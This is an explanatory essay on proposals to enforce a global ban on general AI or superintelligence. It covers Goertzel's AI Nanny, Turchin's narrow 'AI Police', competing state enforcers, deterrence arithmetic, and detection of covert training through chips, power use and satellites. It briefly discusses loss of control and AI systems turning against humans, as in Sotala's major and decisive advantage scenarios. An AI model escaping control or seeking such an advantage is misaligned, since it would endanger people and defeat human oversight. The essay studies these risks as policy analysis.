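# Using Superior Narrow AI to Enforce a Worldwide Ban on General AI

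## The proposal and where it came from

Several writers on AI policy have considered a worldwide ban on AI systems that match or exceed human ability in all areas. A state or coalition would enforce the ban, using specialized AI to find and stop anyone who tried to build such systems. No government has adopted the plan, and the writer who set it out most fully called it dangerous.

In its simplest form the argument has five steps:

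1. Nobody knows how to make AI that is much more capable than humans reliably do what its makers intend, so nobody should build it yet.
2. A single project anywhere could endanger everyone, so a ban has to cover every country.
3. No world authority can impose such a ban, and states that are racing one another are unlikely to agree to it.
4. AI systems that do one kind of task are safe enough to keep, and some of them are very useful for surveillance, intelligence and war.
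5. A state or coalition far enough ahead in those systems could supply the missing enforcement.

Experts differ widely on how dangerous general AI would be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans on all tasks. They also estimate how long competitors would take to catch up under a partial ban. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. How much those delays matter depends on how far the leading systems are from superintelligence, which they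 admit is unclear.

They think an agreement between states is more likely than the argument above implies, because they believe world leaders would act if they understood the risk. If that is right, the case for letting one power impose a ban is much weaker, since the two strongest states could agree on a ban and press the rest to join.

### What a ban would forbid

A *narrow AI tool* is a system for one kind of task, such as reading satellite images, that does not pursue goals of its own across many fields. A *general AI agent* can plan and act on its own across most kinds of intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some proposals would ban general AI agents and others only superintelligence, though in practice the two tend to overlap. Scher and colleagues' draft targets superintelligence, but they want to stop AI development before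 anyone builds a general system that could automate AI research, because such a system might soon produce superintelligence.

Writers also disagree about what counts as a permitted tool. Scher and colleagues judge tools by their application and would allow things like self-driving cars. The physicist Max Tegmark, in his essay *The Hopium Wars*, defines "tool AI" as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI at human level or above on essentially all cognitive tasks, and the only reason it doesn't qualify as tool AI is that nobody yet knows how to control it. A ban based on Tegmark's definition would therefore relax as control improved, unlike a ban based on breadth of ability.

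Either kind of ban has to apply to something inspectors can measure, and most proposals choose training. *Training* creates a model through an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings, called weights, until the system performs well. *Inference* means running a model that already exists. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive specialized chips, and its scale is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A *training threshold* is a legal limit on that number.

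Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. These limits are well below the compute used to train frontier models. About 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, according to the *Summary* of the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit whose governance team wrote the draft. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones at that scale.

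A fixed threshold weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have historically improved by a factor of three a year, so the same capability needs a third as many operations each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer have to report it. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore restricts research as well as training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware, even if states can verify an agreement. Training limits also don't stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists. Preventing that would require controls on inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

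### From Goertzel's AI Nanny to Turchin's AI police

The idea of an AI that guards against other AI began with a proposal for a machine far more powerful than a narrow AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a single system to keep dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out how to create superintelligence safely. He developed the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence far beyond the human level transforms the world.

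Goertzel's Nanny would have worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots and a fixed set of goals. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He thought it necessary because technology lets people do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and because human institutions are too slow to keep watch. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that people could trust to be benevolent.

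One objection was that all this would require a world government. He answered that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anybody, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do now. Later proposals still divide into these two types.

Goertzel called the Nanny's intelligence only mildly superhuman, but he also placed it as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is superintelligence by the definition given earlier, so his plan would begin by building what a ban is supposed to prevent. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the related objection that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. In reply, Goertzel proposed telling the machine to stay open to the possibility that it had misread its goals, but he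 conceded that it might misread that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over.

In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin kept the idea of an AI guardian but removed its general intelligence. He argued that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back the control problem, the difficulty of keeping a system more capable than its makers under their direction. Yet he also believed that only something with AI's powers could watch every laboratory in the world, and he described this as a contradiction in which AGI must both exist and not exist. To resolve it, he proposed a system that gets its power from huge amounts of data and other resources and has little general reasoning ability. His model was software like Palantir's, which searches large databases about people for hidden connections.

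A system like that needs an owner, and Turchin thought the most likely one was the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, naming the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Chinese government. Such a service already has secret data, money and mathematicians; he put the NSA at about 40,000 staff and a budget of about $10 billion. It can also use what civilian researchers publish without publishing its own work.

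Turchin also chose spies because a state with a winning lead may not know that it has one. Rivals hide or exaggerate their strength, as the Soviet Union did in 1947 when it hinted that the atomic secret was no longer secret, so the lead has to begin with information. His favorite precedent is the British machine that helped break the German Enigma cipher. He argued that the codebreakers could tell they were ahead because the Germans never switched to harder codes. The machine is a good example of a recognizable lead, but a weaker example of one that wins by itself, since the Allies still had to fight the war.

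The plan has four steps:

1. Gain a decisive advantage and know that you have it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Set up a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", to control sources of global risk, including unauthorized AI research.
4. Ban advanced AI research altogether, or let it advance slowly along some safe path.

Turchin wrote that this plan is "not what we recommend". He presented it as what a hypothetical rational agent would do, and warned that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral because it amounts to starting a war against the whole world without overwhelming superiority. He would have much preferred that all countries form a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, but thought this unlikely without a shock such as a dangerous pandemic. He thought even that committee would need AI Police. His position is not entirely consistent, since he ends the paper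 by suggesting that the narrow route may be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

Removing general intelligence from the guardian deals with Goertzel's difficulty but creates another. Under Turchin's plan, people would have to control a government with unmatched surveillance instead of the machine Goertzel proposed, and Turchin himself feared global totalitarian rule.

The plan also rested on a view of the technology that is now outdated. In 2018 Turchin wrote that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged. By June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was describing the reverse. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that general models went in four years from barely writing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, upended cybersecurity. A state that wanted the best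 hacking or intelligence tools today would probably turn to a general model, and the ban might not allow it to build a better one.

### Four candidate enforcers

In Turchin's proposal, one state enforces the ban alone. The best-known plans for a single dominant state do not rely on narrow AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build superintelligence, uses it to gain a *decisive strategic advantage* (a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep doing so), and then shuts down competing projects. They reject this plan as reckless. Turchin's state would avoid building superintelligence, but he admitted that narrow AI would mostly yield only a *major strategic advantage*, a large lead that rivals can still resist or erode.

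A coalition of democracies is the second candidate. Amodei proposed such an "entente" in 2024, in a passage that *The Hopium Wars* quotes. Democracies would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep key resources from their adversaries. They would use AI for military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that joined them, until their adversaries were better off giving up the competition. This plan for winning a race depends on building the general AI that a ban would forbid. Tegmark called it a "suicide race" because he thinks both sides lose if either builds general AI before anybody can control it. In his 2026 essay, Amodei still wants the coalition to lead, but he adds mandatory safety tests and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, and allows that stricter measures may become necessary.

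Scher and colleagues give the task to the United States and China together. Their draft agreement forbids members to build superintelligence, requires them to accept the training thresholds, and bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the two powers, governs by unanimous consent, and a technical body beneath it keeps definitions and thresholds up to date. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other specific applications stay legal. The draft relies on tracking AI chips to detect breaches. It allows sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted attacks on offending facilities, and it includes limits meant to restrain the enforcers. A member may leave on twelve months' notice. The conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record over years of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems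 to pursue the goals their makers intend), which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

This enforcer's power comes from the combined influence of two superpowers and from a chip industry with few suppliers. It doesn't need a lead in narrow AI, and Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. It does need the two countries to remain dominant. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a restraint regime can form around them because they dominate both AI and world politics and can each bring their allies along. The arrangement would be harder to build if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer states sided clearly with either power.

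In the fourth possibility, rival states restrain each other without a common enforcer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival powers will sabotage any state that bids for AI dominance, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. Each rival judges for itself which projects are too threatening. There is no general ban, and all of them continue to build AI for their economies and armed forces.

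| Enforcer | Described by | Aim | Why others would comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | Turchin | Stop unauthorized advanced AI | Its lead in narrow AI, on top of nuclear and intelligence power | An overrated lead could bring on a world war |
| Coalition of democracies | Amodei | Stay ahead of autocracies | Military superiority, denial of chips, a share in the benefits | Members build what a ban would forbid |
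| United States and China jointly | Scher and colleagues | Ban superintelligence | Joint pressure, sanctions, control of chips | The two main rivals must first agree |
| Rivals against one another | Hendrycks and colleagues | Prevent any one state's monopoly | Fear of sabotage | Rivals must be able to see and reach each other's projects |

Barnett and Scher rated three comparable scenarios for risk. They rated an internationally coordinated halt low for loss of control over AI and for war, and middling for "lock-in", by which they mean a lasting bad order such as a stable global dictatorship. They rated the US National Project high on all three risks, and mutual sabotage high for war and middling for the other two. Both openly favor the halt, and Scher later co-wrote the draft agreement, so the ratings are better read as a statement of their case than as independent evidence. The US National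 Project's high rating for loss of control also comes from racing to superintelligence, which Turchin's state would not do. Its ratings for war and lock-in are harder to dismiss for Turchin's state, which would also have to impose its will on other nuclear powers and then watch everyone.

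## How a lead in narrow AI would become an enforced ban

Having the best narrow AI tools does not by itself stop anyone from building general AI. To turn the lead into a ban, a state needs six things to be true, and the plan fails differently without each one:

1. **The lead exists.** Without it, rivals can block or copy whatever the enforcer does, and the ban is only a request.
2. **The enforcer knows it has the lead.** A state that underrates itself never acts, and a state that overrates itself may start a war and lose it.
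3. **It can find breaches.** If it can't, covert projects go ahead and only the states that obey pay for the ban.
4. **It can stop what it finds.** If it can't, it just watches the forbidden project finish.
5. **It is willing to act.** Stopping a project may mean attacking another country, and leaders may decide that the ban isn't worth that.
6. **Others expect it to act.** If they don't, they will try their luck, and the enforcer will have to use force again and again where a believable threat would have been enough.

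Credible threats and effective enforcement tools can each make up for some weakness in the other. Rivals who fear the enforcer may obey even if its tools are mediocre, at least until somebody tests it. An enforcer that could stop every project without fail wouldn't need anyone to believe its threats.

Still, the whole chain can be unlikely even if each condition is fairly likely. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney evaluates a related argument, that China would sabotage an American race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the United States would back down. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American projects by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down, for a combined probability of about 25%. Similarly, if six conditions each had an 80% chance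 of holding given the ones before, all six would hold about 26% of the time.

### A major lead or a decisive one

The distinction between a major and a decisive advantage comes from Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), which is about AI systems turning against people, not about states. A decisive advantage, a term Sotala took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete world domination. A major advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths.

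By that test every large nuclear power already has a major advantage, yet none of them can make the others obey. Turchin borrowed the term, applied it to states, and used it more loosely. He also warned that the smaller the advantage, the more uncertain and violent any attempt to use it would be.

Sotala argues that an AI doesn't have to beat humans at everything to be dangerous. It only needs the abilities that matter, such as cyberwarfare, and how good it has to be depends on the defenses it meets. By the same reasoning, a state might overpower others with a few excellent narrow tools, especially countries with weak cyber defenses and no nuclear weapons.

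Nuclear-armed states are much harder to overpower. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that even general AI would not let a state confidently disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a single strike. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, and the target can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its controls off any network. A nuclear power can therefore respond to threats over any issue that matters enough to it by risking nuclear use.

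Turchin was more hopeful. He imagined narrow AI locating all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or solving nuclear strategy as a program solves a board game, though he thought a perfect model of the world was unlikely without general AI. Fearon's argument looks stronger, because the attacker must get almost everything right the first time. If Fearon is right, an enforcer's lead could be decisive over most countries but only major over the few with secure nuclear forces. The United States and China, the states most able to build general AI, are both nuclear powers.

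The lead also has to be in a kind of AI that is useful for policing. Turchin noted that software for analyzing data about people could immediately serve as his AI Police. The owner of a program that won at nuclear strategy would have to develop another means of policing quickly.

### Knowing about the lead while it lasts

Turchin thought a decisive lead from narrow AI might last no more than a year. He gave no calculation for this, but competition in AI makes a fairly short lead plausible. In that time the enforcer would have to recognize its lead, decide to use it, make other states accept the ban, and set up the surveillance to police it.

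Turchin thought the enforcer would first need fairly invasive surveillance of its rivals, because rivals hide their strength. If neither side could tell who was ahead, he thought both might refrain from attacking, which would keep the peace but produce no ban.

The enforcer also has to convince others that it has a lead, but doing so can weaken that lead. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from capabilities that stop working once others know about them. Secret access to foreign computer networks is mostly of the second kind. Germany kept using Enigma because it did not know that Britain could read it, and would have changed the cipher if Britain had used its codebreaking as a threat. An enforcer could use hidden access to find projects and perhaps sabotage them, but could not easily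 use it to scare anyone beforehand. Turchin accepted that a demonstration might be necessary to make others comply, but demonstrating this kind of lead would use up part of it.

A state can also have a lead, know about it and decline to use it. Pimpale's example is the United States, which from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s was the only country with practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea went no further than a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. Unlike Bostrom, Pimpale therefore counts plausible political will as part of a decisive advantage.

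Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes victory nearly certain, from an overwhelming one, which also lets the winner avoid nearly all losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose trade, or even cities, by using it. Its leaders could therefore have good reasons to hesitate to enforce a ban, and rivals would know this.

### When breaking the ban does not pay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a covert project. Let *p* be the chance that the enforcer detects the project, and *s* the chance that it stops a project it has detected. Let *G* be what the government gains if the project succeeds and *L* what it loses if the enforcer stops it. The enforcer stops the project with probability *p* × *s*, so on average the attempt is worth:

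(1 − *ps*) × *G* − *ps* × *L*

If obeying the ban is worth zero, breaking it does not pay when this amount is negative, which happens when:

*p* × *s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The numbers here are illustrative. If the gain and the loss are equal, deterrence requires *p* × *s* to exceed 0.5. An enforcer that detects 80% of projects and stops 70% of those it detects has a *p* × *s* of 0.56, which is just enough. The real values would depend on how well the tools for finding and disabling projects worked.

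The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. It rises to 0.9 if the gain is nine times the loss, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance might think the ratio of gain to loss was even higher.

The loss may also be very small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND argue that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as a state whose program a rival destroys, because either way it ends up without the program. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote and dispute this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. If the argument is right, *L* in the formula is close to zero and the bar is close to 1, which no realistic enforcer could clear.

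Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state that races anyway. The state has to spend resources on protecting its project, and if it continues despite escalating attacks, everyone learns how hostile its intentions are. This is a reasonable defense of mutual sabotage, where slowing a rival counts as success, but it helps the enforcer of a ban less, because the enforcer has to keep the project from ever finishing.

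To raise *L*, the enforcer could threaten things other than the project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described, calls this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which imposes a penalty even if the act succeeds. MIRI expects punishment to carry a much higher risk of escalation. It also allows that caution could help the enforcer, because leaders may refuse a gamble that is favorable on average if losing would be bad enough.

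MIRI also raises a circular problem. A state might use threats to make its rivals accept inspections, but a threat to punish breaches has little force until the state can detect them, which is what the inspections were for. As a solution, the essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at things that are easier to watch, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. The enforcer of a ban would face the same problem, and the same solution might help.

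### Deterrence can hold while the ban fails

The formula describes a government that weighs gains and losses in the ordinary way and judges the odds correctly. Some governments won't. Leaders may believe that a rival is about to destroy them, or may underrate the enforcer. Suppose three determined projects go ahead anyway, and the enforcer stops each one with a probability of 0.56. The chance that it stops all three is 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56, or about 18%. If it stops each with a probability of 0.95, the chance rises to about 86%. More attempts make the arithmetic worse:

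| Chance of stopping each project | All of 3 projects stopped | All of 10 projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 18% | under 1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

These figures assume that the outcomes for the three projects are independent. If the enforcer tends to succeed or fail against all three together, for example because the same flaw in its tools could let them all through, its chance of stopping all three is higher than 18% but no more than 56%.

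Most laws remain useful even when many offenders get away. Police who catch half of all burglars, for example, may keep burglary down. But one completed superintelligence might end the ban for good, so the enforcer would have to stop nearly everyone who tries to build one, including people its threats don't deter. A ban on general AI agents might leave somewhat more room for error, because the enforcer could still find and shut down an agent after someone had built it, provided the agent had not already helped to build something more capable.

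*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds the same gap in a model where countries agree to hold back their AI development but may secretly cheat. Inspectors have a limited window to catch a cheat, initially 12 months for the country that is behind. If they make *m* findings a month on average, the chance of catching the cheat within *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Cheating stops being worthwhile at only about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of detection in time. This is lower than the 50% in the simpler example partly because countries in the model also benefit from cooperation itself.

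But at that rate, which is just enough to deter, a secret breakout still succeeds about 68% of the time. The average wait for a finding is about 31 months, much longer than the year Turchin estimated a lead in narrow AI would last. By the model's formula, cutting the breakout's chance of success to 5% would take about 0.25 findings a month, roughly eight times as many.

The formula also shows why MIRI's earlier lines would help. If the forbidden activity begins 24 months before the dangerous system is ready instead of 12, the enforcer needs only half as many findings a month to have the same chance of catching it. But earlier lines also mean a broader ban, which would cover more harmless work.

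### How the enforcer's threats could make rivals hurry

The chances of detection and interruption would rise as the enforcer built up its system. Suppose *p* × *s* is 0.2 today and will be 0.56 in a year. A government whose bar is 0.5 will obey the ban next year, but today it has good reason to start a project and finish it before the enforcer is ready. A state that announced the ban before it could enforce it would therefore encourage its rivals to hurry. Sotala describes the same pressure among competing AI systems, any of which might attack despite a slim chance of success if it expected that chance to shrink.

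Rivals might also attack the enforcer itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that other governments might start a preventive war, or develop AI more and more recklessly to keep up, if they feared that American AI would threaten their survival. They are writing about powerful general AI, but a lead in narrow AI that looked decisive could have the same effect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about a rival's AI than on what is true, and gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that attacked out of desperation. Rivals could therefore attack an enforcer because they wrongly believed it had a decisive lead.

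A threat works better when it comes with a promise not to punish a target that complies. The strategist Thomas Schelling's example was "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) builds on this to explain why powerful states so often fail to coerce others. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) finds that strong states succeed only a third of the time, and also attributes their failures to targets' fear of being punished even if they comply.

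The deterrence formula can include this fear as a probability *q*, as the government sees it, that the enforcer will inflict the loss *L* on it even if it obeys. Obeying is then worth −*qL* instead of zero, and the threshold for *p* × *s* rises to (*G* + *qL*) / (*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are equal, the enforcer whose *p* × *s* was 0.56 no longer deters once *q* exceeds 0.12. Rewards for obeying lower the threshold. With *G* and *L* still equal and *q* at zero, a reward worth a fifth of *G* lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4.

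An enforcer's power makes its threats more believable but its promises less so, because a strong state can always come back with another demand. Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers. The scenarios varied which side was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. Respondents found a stronger China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, but a record of keeping the bargain made the assurances more credible. They were more willing to give way when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The respondents were ordinary citizens, not heads of government, but Cebul and colleagues expect the effects to run in the same direction for leaders.

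Libya is a less encouraging precedent. Muammar al-Gadhafi obtained American assurances against regime change before he dismantled his nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime. Leaders asked to give up general AI would probably remember that.

At a minimum, the enforcer would have to assure governments that complied that they would survive, keep their narrow tools and not face further demands. It would also have to obey the ban itself. Delaney thinks that a country sabotaging its rivals' AI while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation, and that accepting limits on its own work would make a settlement easier. Mueller points out that a state can't maximize both the protection of its AI facilities and the openness that would reassure others. An enforcer that hid its best surveillance tools would struggle to prove that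 it wasn't also hiding a general AI agent.

Patell and Guest doubt that a state can easily bind itself before it gains overwhelming power, since its incentives and leaders may change afterward. They think it could reassure rivals more easily if those rivals were unsure that such a lead was coming, or expected it to be brief. An enforcer whose lead lasted only a year would frighten its rivals less, but they would also have less reason to obey it.

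## Finding forbidden AI work with narrow tools

The chance *p* that the enforcer detects a covert project depends on what evidence the project leaves. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity, large buildings with cooling equipment, and usually hundreds of skilled people, all of which leave traces. Narrow tools can detect many of these traces at a large site. They do much worse at smaller sites, some of which could still break the ban within weeks.

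### What the enforcer would have to find

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the most detailed numbers. It would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and cap further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Anyone with a cluster that has the computing power of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep it at a site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to list all such clusters.

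Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Very few private individuals own that many chips. They expect clusters near the limit to be hard to find, and they rate how much various methods would help foreign inspectors at each size:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity monitoring | Tracking of chip sales |
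|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgments, not test results. The most worrying cluster size is 1,000, because a cluster that big could break the ban in 12 days and satellites might well miss it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites may start to fail below about 10 megawatts (MW), enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Newer chips do more with the same power, so more computing will fit below that limit. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in a public database of data centers, estimates that one Google site has 199,000 H100-equivalents running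 on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028, about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt.

### The traces a project leaves

Chip purchases are probably the best place to start, because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. A narrow software tool could compare sales records, customs data and company accounts and flag chips that go missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because new training methods let many small sites work together.

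Chips already sold are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. The other 4.5 million include chips in China and chips held by smaller firms, and hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips.

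Electricity use reveals the largest sites. A one-gigawatt data center draws about as much power as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Software could search grid records and satellite images for large power users with no obvious purpose. Some would turn out to be aluminum smelters or desalination plants, which draw similar amounts of power. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted it into a data center.

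Data centers turn most of their electricity into heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed ones. It also suggests borrowing the image-classifying software analysts developed for nuclear non-proliferation, perhaps the clearest example of a narrow AI tool in this field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and plan its visits.

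Satellite and aerial photographs reveal more about a data center's construction than its operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the company building it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was still not quite finished in August. Also in April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a Memphis data center belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had permission for 15. In both cases people already knew where to look. The study concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, or to following them once they are running, because little changes outside except the parked cars.

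A forbidden project's staff can also give it away. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. Intelligence services could therefore watch for well-known specialists who stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. Software that searches personal records for hidden connections, like the Palantir-style system Turchin had in mind, could help with this, but it would also be easy to use for other purposes. The method works less well on a project that trains unknown people, or that needs fewer people because AI does more of the work.

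Network traffic matters most when a project divides its training among several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfer patterns, but warns that a competent adversary might be able to defeat this. Traffic is more useful inside a declared data center, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips so that they have enough capacity to run a model but not to train one. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, though it requires physical access.

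### How well satellite mapping works

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one of the few detection efforts with published accuracy figures. Epoch's analysts usually learn of a data center from news reports, company announcements or existing databases. They then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. They identify the type of cooling equipment and count its units and fans. Using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives them the power available to the computers, which they use to estimate the number of chips.

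At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, nearly identical to the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. A further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it might be somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar sites. Its estimates can also be badly wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. One such mistake led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building that was far too small for that much power. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

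All of these figures measure how well analysts assess data centers they have already found. The closest measure of how well they find data centers is coverage. Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges missing many sites below 100 MW.

This isn't a fair test of what an enforcer could do, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and has no spies or secret satellites. But most of the owners it missed were presumably not trying to hide. An intelligence service would find more sites, but the owners it was looking for would expect the search and could try to hide from it.

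Superior narrow AI plays a modest part in this work. The main model is a fairly simple regression, and analysts recognize many of the buildings by eye. Epoch AI does use advanced AI to search for permits and company statements, but those tools are language models, which are general systems. A lead in narrow AI would help an enforcer go through more images and records faster, but it would help much less with finding a small site that barely appears in them.

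### What only cooperation can provide

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification. They are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The six layers are:

1. security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do
2. devices that tap the data passing between chips
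3. sensors that measure things like power use, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing
4. protected channels for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work, including spying and signals interception

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Layers can also protect one another, since tampering with chips takes people, any of whom might talk. Published contributor lists, which name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, give an idea of how many could be involved.

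Much of this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until research advances substantially. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such device, a tamper-proof case that holds an AI chip and a second processor. The second processor could prove, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective each would be.

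They treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. An enforcer would have to rely on these methods if other countries did not cooperate. Of the six layers, only intelligence work fully suits an enforcer acting alone. A whistleblower program could also run without the suspect government's help, but it would lose useful features such as regular private meetings with employees. An enforcer that controlled the chip factories could require security features in new chips, but it would still have to find the older chips.

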